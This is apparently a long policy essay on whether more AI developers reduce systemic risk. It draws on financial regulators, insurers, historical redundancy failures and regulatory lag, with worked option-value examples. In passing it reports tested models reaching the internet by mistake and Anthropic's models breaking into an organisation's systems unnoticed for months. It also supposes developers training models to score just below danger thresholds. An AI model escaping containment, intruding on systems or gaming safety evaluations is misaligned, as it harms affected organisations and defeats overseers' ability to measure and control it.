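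Andrew Bailey is more worried. He chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. In a letter to G20 finance ministers dated August 28, 2026, he called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for global finance. He advised firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He also asked authorities to support the safe release of models (FSB, 2026, press release).

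Bailey's scenario differs from the ECB paper's. He fears that attackers will use AI against a technology company on which many banks depend, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his concern about "highly concentrated third-party service providers". The banks could be harmed even if they used no AI themselves. More AI developers would not protect them and might give attackers more models to choose from, but more cloud and software suppliers could limit the damage from each attack.

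Developers also share sources of money. Bailey warns in his letter that AI firms, cloud providers and chip companies are financially intertwined, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that "circular financing" makes it hard to judge real demand. If a chipmaker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy its chips, a fall in confidence can hurt both. Several developers could then run short of money in the same month and might cut safety work, though none of the warnings goes that far.

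### What insurers expect

Insurers have particular reason to care whether failures coincide. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, it should expect about 10 a year, and more than 19 only about once in 300 years. Now suppose half of each company's risk comes from a flaw in an AI model they all use. The average is still 10 claims a year, but about once in 200 years all 1,000 companies will claim together. An insurer that set its prices by the average alone would charge the same in both cases and could go bankrupt in the second.

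*The AI resilience challenge*, by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen (November 23, 2026), distinguishes concentration, where many firms use the same provider, from correlation, where separate systems fail alike because they have similar data or decision logic. Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that correlation is harder to see and may first appear as a pattern of complaints, claims or lawsuits at unconnected companies.

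The report sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. Ordinary insurance policies can cover the mildest risks, whose losses are limited and understandable. The worst are systemic risks, where nobody can determine the causes or size of the losses in advance. The largest of these may need public-private schemes like those for terrorism and natural catastrophes.

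The study by HSG and Zurich relies on expert opinion from interviews with 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study doesn't measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost, and Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that it gives no probabilities for its four zones. Its example of a shared dependency, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, did not directly involve AI. A white paper by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also describes what could happen. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports its warning that flaws in widely used models "may generate correlated losses" across borders and industries, unlike a flood or an earthquake, which stays in one region.

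Zurich and St. Gallen suggest checking whether the danger is growing by watching for higher premiums, lower limits on cover, new exclusions and tougher demands for documentation. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, rather than adding exclusions. That is mildly reassuring, because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they set prices largely from past claims, and a flaw that many companies share may cause hardly any claims before causing a large number in a single year.

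## What many suppliers did for safety in other industries

Insurers have few AI claims to learn from, but farmers, investors, aircraft makers and governments have relied on several suppliers for decades. The protection people got depended more on what the suppliers had in common than on how many there were.

### Many seed companies, one inherited trait

In 1970, American farmers could buy many corn hybrids from many seed companies. A company makes hybrid seed by crossing two lines of corn, so it has to stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the pollen-producing tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, companies saved that labour by breeding in a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stops a plant from making pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and corn inherits it from the female parent, so hybrids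 with very different genes in the nucleus could all carry the same cytoplasm. *The Corn Blight Problem*, by Bauer, estimates that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 had Texas cytoplasm.

When the companies adopted the trait, they didn't know it made corn vulnerable to southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor fungal disease. A new strain of the fungus appeared in a few Midwestern fields in 1969. It spread through the southeastern states from February 1970 and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. Forecasters had expected 83.1 bushels an acre, but farmers harvested 71.7. According to Bauer, the country lost about 700 million bushels of an expected 4.8 billion, although drought caused some of that. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at 16% of the crop, or about $8 billion in today's money. AgWeb's *When the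 Corn Died* puts it at 25%.

Some plant pathologists had seen the danger. Researchers in Wisconsin noticed that a different disease, yellow leaf blight, was severely damaging plants with the Texas cytoplasm but barely affecting their male counterparts. UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) recounts that the researchers then planted otherwise identical lines side by side and confirmed that the cytoplasm made the difference. AgWeb reports that in the spring of 1970, Art Hooker of the University of Illinois warned that the variety among hybrids hid a weakness they shared.

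*Reconsidering the Lessons* argues that the seed industry was unlucky rather than grossly negligent. That seems fair for the original decision, since the trait was useful and its drawback was unknown. It is less convincing for the last year or so before the epidemic, when there was evidence to act on. But a company that went back to pulling tassels by hand would have had higher costs than its rivals.

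The epidemic lasted only one season. Farmers planted more resistant seed in 1971 than anyone had expected, though Bauer gives most of the credit that year to cool, dry weather. Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, says the solution was in place after one cycle of seed production, and that two years after the epidemic the average yield was 10% higher than ever before. Farmers could recover quickly because ordinary corn, without the Texas cytoplasm, still existed and breeders knew how to grow it.

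The blight closely parallels the worry about AI models that different companies train on much the same data. Recovery might be harder for AI. If a flaw came from one developer's latest training run, customers could go back to an older model. But if it came from the method that every developer uses, there might be no equivalent of ordinary corn until somebody invented one.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

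Engineers have tried to protect critical systems from software errors by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. This is called N-version programming, and its early advocates assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases.

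The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But they tended to fail on the same cases. If failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million cases, given how often each one failed. They did so on 1,255. Three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one case, but they did so on 704. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

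About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams geographically hadn't helped. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several of the common mistakes.

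One can object that the programmers were students and that the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. Extra versions still helped in the experiment. The published counts imply that in an average group of three programs, at least two were wrong on about 37 cases in a million, while the average single program was wrong on about 700. Voting therefore made failure about 19 times rarer, but it would have made failure more than 600 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

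Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found that several versions were more reliable on average than one in every controlled experiment they knew of. They also warn about averages, because some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three programs did considerably worse than some of the single programs. Someone who buys a particular system therefore can't assume it will be as reliable as the average.

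### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen even if the teams never communicated. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. It measures how hard that input is. Two teams working separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

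P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens.

Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program gets them wrong, and each program fails on a tenth of the other 1%. A program then fails on 1,000 inputs in a million. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but they actually both fail on 100. If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too.

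Eckhardt and Lee considered a case in which the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because inputs vary in difficulty, it takes 17 versions. They chose plausible difficulty levels rather than measuring them, so the figure of 17 is only an illustration.

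Adding versions of a program can even make errors more likely. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a majority vote of three programs picked at random will be wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of five 68%. A vote among AI models would have the same problem on questions that most of them get wrong.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard for a team using method A may be easy for a team using method B, so each method has its own θ:

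P(both fail) = average of θ for A × average of θ for B + covariance of the two

The covariance measures how much the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. If method A tends to do well where method B does badly, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

To continue the example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of hard input. Programs written with method A fail on 18% of the first kind and 2% of the second, and programs written with method B do the reverse. Every program still fails on 1,000 inputs in a million. Two programs written with method A both fail on 164 inputs in a million, but a program written with method A and one written with method B both fail on only 36.

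Littlewood and colleagues point out that if a second method is much less reliable than the first, the pair can be worse than two programs written with the better method. They add that managers rarely know which inputs a method handles badly. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared faults.

Two AI companies with different offices, managers and brands may therefore be about as independent as Knight and Leveson's two universities. Different training data or a different way of building models would be more like Littlewood and Miller's second method. Littlewood and Miller also showed that if any one of five programs is enough to prevent a failure and three equally good methods are available, it is better to split the programs two, two and one among the methods than three, one and one. By that reasoning,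 a fifth developer adds more protection if it uses an uncommon method than if it copies the most popular one.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again now that language models can write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share even more faults than the students' programs did. Versions written by different companies' models would probably share fewer faults, though those models' errors also coincide.

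### Dissimilar computers in airliners

Modern airliners send the pilot's commands through computers, so a fault that disabled all the computers could cause a crash. Airbus guards against this in its A320, A330 and A340 by using computers with different processors and different software. According to the Centre for Software Reliability's *Research on Diversity and Software Fault Tolerance at the CSR*, the early systems of this kind had been in service for many years with no reported safety-relevant failure caused by a software design fault.

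Airbus has the best record of any case here, but it is hard to know how much of that is due to its diverse software. Littlewood and colleagues note that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 and used only diverse processors. Boeing made this choice because keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted their contact with the engineers who design the whole aircraft, and it relied on that contact to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies also test their software exhaustively. The certification of the Airbus aircraft didn't depend on the diversity, which was an additional safeguard.

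Boeing's worry about requirements was reasonable. In October 2008, one of the three units that measure airspeed and attitude on a Qantas A330 began sending false readings. The aircraft pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that an algorithm in the main flight-control computers could not handle that pattern of false readings. Having different teams write the software offers little protection if they all correctly follow a design that fails to cover a case.

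Testing alone can't settle how much diversity helps. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers using the method that Littlewood and colleagues describe would need about 4.6 billion hours of failure-free testing to be 99% confident that a system meets that standard, which is about 500,000 years for a single machine. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments also can't justify assuming that separately developed versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

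### Three rating agencies, one mistake

Before 2008, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominated the business of rating how safe bonds were. Banks were packaging thousands of American home loans into bonds, and needed top ratings to sell these bonds to cautious investors. The bank that created a bond paid for its rating, and could take its business to another agency if it didn't like the result. The agencies also relied on similar data, from years when house prices had mostly risen, and underestimated how many borrowers across the country might default at once.

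The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The other agencies made much the same mistake, so comparing two agencies' ratings before buying would have given an investor little protection, though it would have made the investor more confident.

More competition may have made ratings worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch won business from the two larger agencies, those agencies' corporate bond ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. This is evidence that competition from a third firm can lower the standards of the first two, but it doesn't show that competition caused the crisis, because mortgage bonds are a different market.

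Rating agencies have more in common with third-party evaluators than with AI developers, because both judge other companies' products and are often paid by those companies. A developer that can choose among several evaluators could pick the most lenient, as banks could with rating agencies. But regulators had written ratings into the rules for banks and pension funds, so a top rating was valuable even to investors who doubted it. An AI evaluator's approval is worth less as long as no law requires it, so developers have less reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

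### More guards and less security

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure in three ways.

One problem with redundancy is common-mode error, in which the backup brings down the system it was supposed to protect. For example, a disloyal guard is more dangerous than an outsider because guards have weapons and access. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal and one disloyal guard is enough to let attackers in, a force of ten has a 9.6% chance of including at least one.

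Another is social shirking, where people do less because they expect others to do it. Suppose a guard working alone notices 90% of intruders. Two guards who stayed equally alert would miss only 1%. But if each relaxed and noticed only 65%, the pair would miss 12%, more than the 10% missed by the lone guard.

The last is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a backup exists. NASA, for example, kept flying space shuttles with damaged rubber seals in the boosters, partly because there was a second seal behind the first. In January 1986, cold weather stiffened both seals, and the seven astronauts aboard *Challenger* died.

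Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards, unlike spare parts, affect each other's performance, and thought the same was true wherever people do safety-critical work. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated guards on a computer, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an explanation is coherent, but not how often the effect occurs at real facilities. None of this means that one guard is better than two, but the second may add much less protection than it would if the guards were independent.

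Sagan's argument applies well to AI oversight. When models that Irregular was testing reached the internet by mistake, both Irregular and Anthropic could have checked the connection beforehand, and neither did. Developers might also release models with weaker safeguards if they expect evaluators, cloud companies or the firms that use the models to catch problems the developers miss.

### Two experiences with vaccines

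In October 2004, British regulators suspended the licence of a Liverpool factory where the American company Chiron made flu vaccine, because of bacterial contamination. The US lost about 48 million doses, roughly half of what it had expected for the winter. The contamination did not affect its other main supplier, Aventis Pasteur. But growing the vaccine in hens' eggs took several months, so Aventis could add only a few million doses that season. Health officials asked most healthy adults to go without the vaccine.

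The shortage happened because there were too few suppliers and the remaining one had almost no spare capacity. With five equal suppliers, the country would have lost only a fifth of its doses to the same contamination. This is good evidence for having many suppliers when the harm is a shortage, as it would be if one AI company's service went down. An AI company can add customers faster than a vaccine maker can make more vaccine, but only if it has idle chips.

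In 2020, nobody knew which kind of COVID-19 vaccine would work, so the US government's Operation Warp Speed backed three kinds, with two manufacturers for each. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a modified virus, and Novavax and a partnership of Sanofi and GSK used proteins. The US authorised both messenger RNA vaccines in December 2020. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate their vaccine after it produced a weak immune response in older people, and the US didn't authorise Novavax's until July 2022. A government that had bought only protein vaccines, even from several manufacturers, would have waited much longer.

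The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccines both used a modified virus, and regulators linked both to a rare clotting disorder. One contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, also made both at a plant in Baltimore, where a mix-up between them ruined about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Nearly all Covid vaccines, whatever their technology, trained the immune system to recognise the same spike protein. When the Omicron variant emerged in late 2021 with a heavily altered spike, they all became less effective at preventing infection, though they still did much to prevent severe illness.

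### What made the difference

| Case | What differed | What was shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 1970 | Companies, most of the genes | Texas cytoplasm | About 15% of the crop lost |
| 27 programs | Authors, universities | The problem and its difficult parts | Voting helped, but far less than independence predicts |
| Airbus computers | Processors, software | Requirements | Very few serious failures |
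| Rating agencies | Companies | Data, who paid | All overrated mortgage bonds |
| Flu vaccine, 2004 | Companies, factories | Slow production in eggs | Half the expected supply lost |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Companies, kinds of vaccine | Spike protein, one factory | Two vaccines within a year |

In the two most successful cases, the buyer wanted suppliers to differ and paid for it. Airbus designed the whole aircraft and could insist on dissimilar computers, while the US government paid for several kinds of vaccine knowing that some would probably fail. The seed companies and rating agencies made their own choices, and competition led the firms in each industry to the same one because it was cheaper or brought in more business. AI developers are in a similar position to the seed companies. They tend to adopt whatever training method works best, and nobody is responsible for making sure that some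 of them do something else. A government or a group of large buyers could pay for models trained in unusual ways, but they would have to accept that those models might be worse at first.

A backup also has to be ready in time. A second flight computer can take over almost at once, but a second flu vaccine supplier needed months. Seed companies needed a full cycle of seed production to replace the vulnerable corn, so many farmers planted it again in 1971 and avoided a second bad harvest mainly because of the weather.

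In all of these successes, one working supplier is enough. One good vaccine could protect people even if five others failed, and a plane can fly on the computers that still work. But one failure is enough to cause harm when a dangerous AI model can be downloaded by anyone, so adding developers is more like adding guards who might be disloyal than adding spare computers. The experience of Airbus and Operation Warp Speed is therefore no reason to expect more developers to reduce that risk.

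Some older systems, though, used diversity to catch everyday mistakes in a way that AI users could copy. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the wing flaps on the Airbus A310. If the programs disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. Swedish railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the results differed. Neither design required working out which program was right. A hospital could do the same by running two dissimilar AI models and sending every disagreement to a doctor. This would still miss any mistake that both models made, and it would work only if doctors had time to look at the disagreements.

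## How regulatory lag changes the case for caution

Legislatures usually take longer to agree on a rule than seed companies took to replace the vulnerable corn, and AI developers release several models in the meantime. Whether this delay justifies caution depends mostly on whether people could still undo the harm by the time a rule passed, and whether they would learn anything by waiting.

### Why rules come late

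Regulatory lag has four stages. Somebody has to notice the risk, lawmakers have to agree on a rule, the rule has to come into force, and an agency has to become able to enforce it. A delay at any stage can make speed at the others useless. For example, New York will soon require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but a reporting deadline can't help with an incident that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's models first broke into a real organisation's systems in April 2026, and the company didn't notice until July.

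David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why lag is so hard to avoid. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct if they turn out badly.

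The Collingridge dilemma would exist even if technology advanced slowly. In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant described a "pacing problem", in which new technologies arrive faster than regulators can respond. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) notes that the gap can be closed either by speeding up regulation or by slowing down the technology. Politicians and companies resist slowing the technology much more than speeding up regulation.

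### Five years in Europe

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It covered AI built for particular purposes, such as sorting job applications, and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and negotiators were still arguing about how to treat models like it shortly before they reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers of the most advanced models had to comply from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those requirements until August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

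That is 63 months from proposal to enforcement, or 44 months from the release of ChatGPT. Negotiators agreed on the rules halfway through the 63 months. The EU then formally adopted them and gave companies and officials time to prepare.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office acted quickly, sending developers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

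The EU's capacity to enforce its AI Act is less impressive. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in the last week of July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement.

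The EU has also postponed some of the Act. Rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In the summer of 2025, a group of companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused on July 4, according to Prighter, a firm that helps companies comply with EU law, but in November it proposed a delay. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law and, the National Law Review reports, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason, given in a release reposted as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was to let the necessary standards and support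 measures be ready first.

This precedent shows that it is risky to count on a future law. The date in a statute is good evidence of when a rule will apply, but lawmakers can change it at the last minute.

### American states and the federal government

California moved faster. After its governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, legislators introduced a narrower successor, SB 53, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

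New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a violation and $3 million for a repeat, which is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company covered. The state is still building its enforcement staff. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The registration portal opened on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney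 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

These laws were quicker than the EU's partly because they demand less. They mostly require developers to disclose their safety practices, without setting detailed technical standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

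In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law, an AI Act meant to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, then postponed it. The Justice Department and xAI sued to block it. The governor signed a weaker replacement, based on notices to the public, on May 14, 2026. No court had ruled by then and the original law had not taken effect, so it was never enforced in the two years after it passed. The privacy group EPIC says the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

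The federal government has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. It also told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The task force began on January 9, 2026, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal to override state laws for three years. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

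As of November 29, 2026, none of these efforts had become a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state law without a statute, and the leading bill in Congress has since moved towards protecting stronger state laws. But the challenges could lengthen the lag even if they all fail, because a developer may put off preparing for a law it expects a court to strike down.

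### Slower than the models

The four versions of Claude Opus from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 came out about 12 weeks apart on average. The table shows how many new versions a developer would release at that pace between each rule's proposal and its enforcement.

| Rule | Proposed | Enforceable | Lag | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, advanced general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | 22 |
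| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months | 28 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 4 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 8 |

Counting model versions slightly exaggerates the problem, because a rule that applies to every large developer doesn't need rewriting for each new model. It is better to compare the time a law takes with the time dangerous capabilities take to spread, because a rule comes too late once people have copied a dangerous model's weights. Raschka and Epoch AI put the best open-weight models only three or four months behind the best closed ones, and even California's law took three or four times as long.

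Future models may change faster still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

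Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Simple extrapolations of other trends suggest that the superhuman researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028.

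These forecasts have changed a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI was advancing at only about 65% of the pace in their group's best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April the group was shortening its forecasts, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published the November update quickly and may have made modelling errors. Some of their data are developers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which may be too optimistic.

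Lag is a concern even if the forecast is four years too early. A law proposed in December 2026 that took as long as the EU's rules would become enforceable in March 2032, which would still be too late for the first superhuman AI researcher. One that moved as quickly as California's could be in force by the end of 2027. So there is still time for some rules, but probably not for ones that need five years of negotiation and preparation.

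### When it pays to wait

Lag alone doesn't justify holding a system back. Suppose deploying an AI system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 5% chance that the system is unsafe and causes a permanent loss of 300. Deploying now is worth

20 − 0.05 × 300 = 5

That is better than never deploying it. But suppose people can wait one period, learn for certain whether the system is safe, and deploy it only if it is. They give up the first period's benefit and avoid the loss entirely:

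0.95 × 10 = 9.5

So waiting is better, even though deploying now is also worthwhile. The extra 4.5 is what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

Now suppose someone can shut the system down after one period if it proves unsafe, and the damage by then is only 30. A safe system still yields 20, while an unsafe one yields 10 before the shutdown and costs 30. Deploying now is worth

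0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (10 − 30) = 18

Waiting is still worth only 9.5, so caution now loses more value than it saves. The system has a 5% chance of being unsafe in both cases, but the better choice depends on whether anyone can stop the harm in time.

| | Deploy now | Wait one period, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm, waiting reveals whether it is safe | 5 | 9.5 |
| Harm can be halted, waiting reveals whether it is safe | 18 | 9.5 |
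| Permanent harm, waiting reveals nothing | 5 | 0 |

In the last row, waiting and then deploying blindly would give 10 − 15 = −5, so the best choice after waiting would be never to deploy. If nobody learns anything during a pause, its only effect is to lose the first period's benefit.

Regulatory lag lowers the chance that someone can halt the harm in time. If that chance is q, deploying now is worth 5 + 13q, which exceeds 9.5 when q is above about 35%. An agency with legal authority, enough staff and early news of incidents could raise q well above that, as could a technical shutdown mechanism. New York's governor has said the state could require an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. A developer can also halt its own system without a law, as long as it notices the problem. For a dangerous model with published weights, q is close to zero however good the agency is.

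It is generous to assume that waiting one period reveals with certainty whether a system is safe. If a safety test never rejects a safe system but misses some unsafe ones, waiting for its result is better than deploying immediately only when the test catches at least 69% of the unsafe ones. The case for delay therefore depends on the quality of the tests that people would run during it.

### What economists add

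Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the basic idea for natural environments in 1974. A government that preserves a valley can still build a dam there later, but it can't easily restore the valley once the dam is built. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's value, it should build only if the expected benefit is more than slightly positive.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, industries can switch from an old technology to a more productive new one that may cause a disaster. If it does, some industries can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress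 is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies adopt too fast because other people bear part of the damage.

In their main model, people learn about harms simply because time passes. Joshua Gans (2025) objects in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that people may learn about harms mainly by using the technology. If so, delaying adoption also delays learning, and adopting AI sooner can be better, particularly if people can reverse the decision.

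A limited trial can combine the two arguments. Suppose nobody can learn whether the system is safe without using it, so they deploy it to a tenth of users in the first period. If the benefits and the harm both shrink to a tenth, a safe system yields 1 + 10 and an unsafe one yields 1 − 30. The trial is worth

0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 29 = 9

Deploying to a tenth of users first is nearly as good as waiting and learning for free (9.5), and much better than deploying to everyone at once (5). It works for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but not for a model that could help one person design a virus, since that person might be among the first tenth.

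### The costs of acting early

Delay also harms people, although they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. If an AI system would find treatments for fatal diseases, people will die while approval is pending. In the example, raising the benefit from 10 to 20 per period makes deploying now worth 25 and waiting worth 19. Deploying now becomes the better choice above a benefit of about 14, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about waiting if they expect different benefits.

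Nick Bostrom takes this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Everyone now alive will eventually die without a medical breakthrough, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He concludes that people now alive should often accept a considerable risk of catastrophe, though many versions of his calculation favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He deliberately counts only people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations should be more cautious, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a few years' delay would do them little harm.

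Early rules can also be mistaken. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that lawmakers keep writing rules for a form of AI that is about to change. When general-purpose models arrived, negotiators added a threshold for training computation to the AI Act. Developers then found that they could make models more capable by letting them compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have had the same problem if it had become law.

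One possible fix is a rule that applies only when models reach some measured level of danger. Leicht doubts that current tests are good enough for this. Companies won't know whether the rule covers them if the trigger is vague, but a developer may be able to train its model to score just below a precise one. Leicht also sees little reason for politicians to champion a law that has no immediate effect.

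This is the option-value argument applied to laws. A detailed rule is hard to reverse, so lawmakers may do better to wait until they know more. The EU's experience supports this up to a point, because even changing the dates for high-risk systems took eight months from proposal to law. But this is an argument only against bad rules that would be hard to change. Leicht himself opposed the ban on state AI laws because governments might need to act quickly. He also supports transparency requirements, which are useful whatever form AI takes and help governments find out what that form is.

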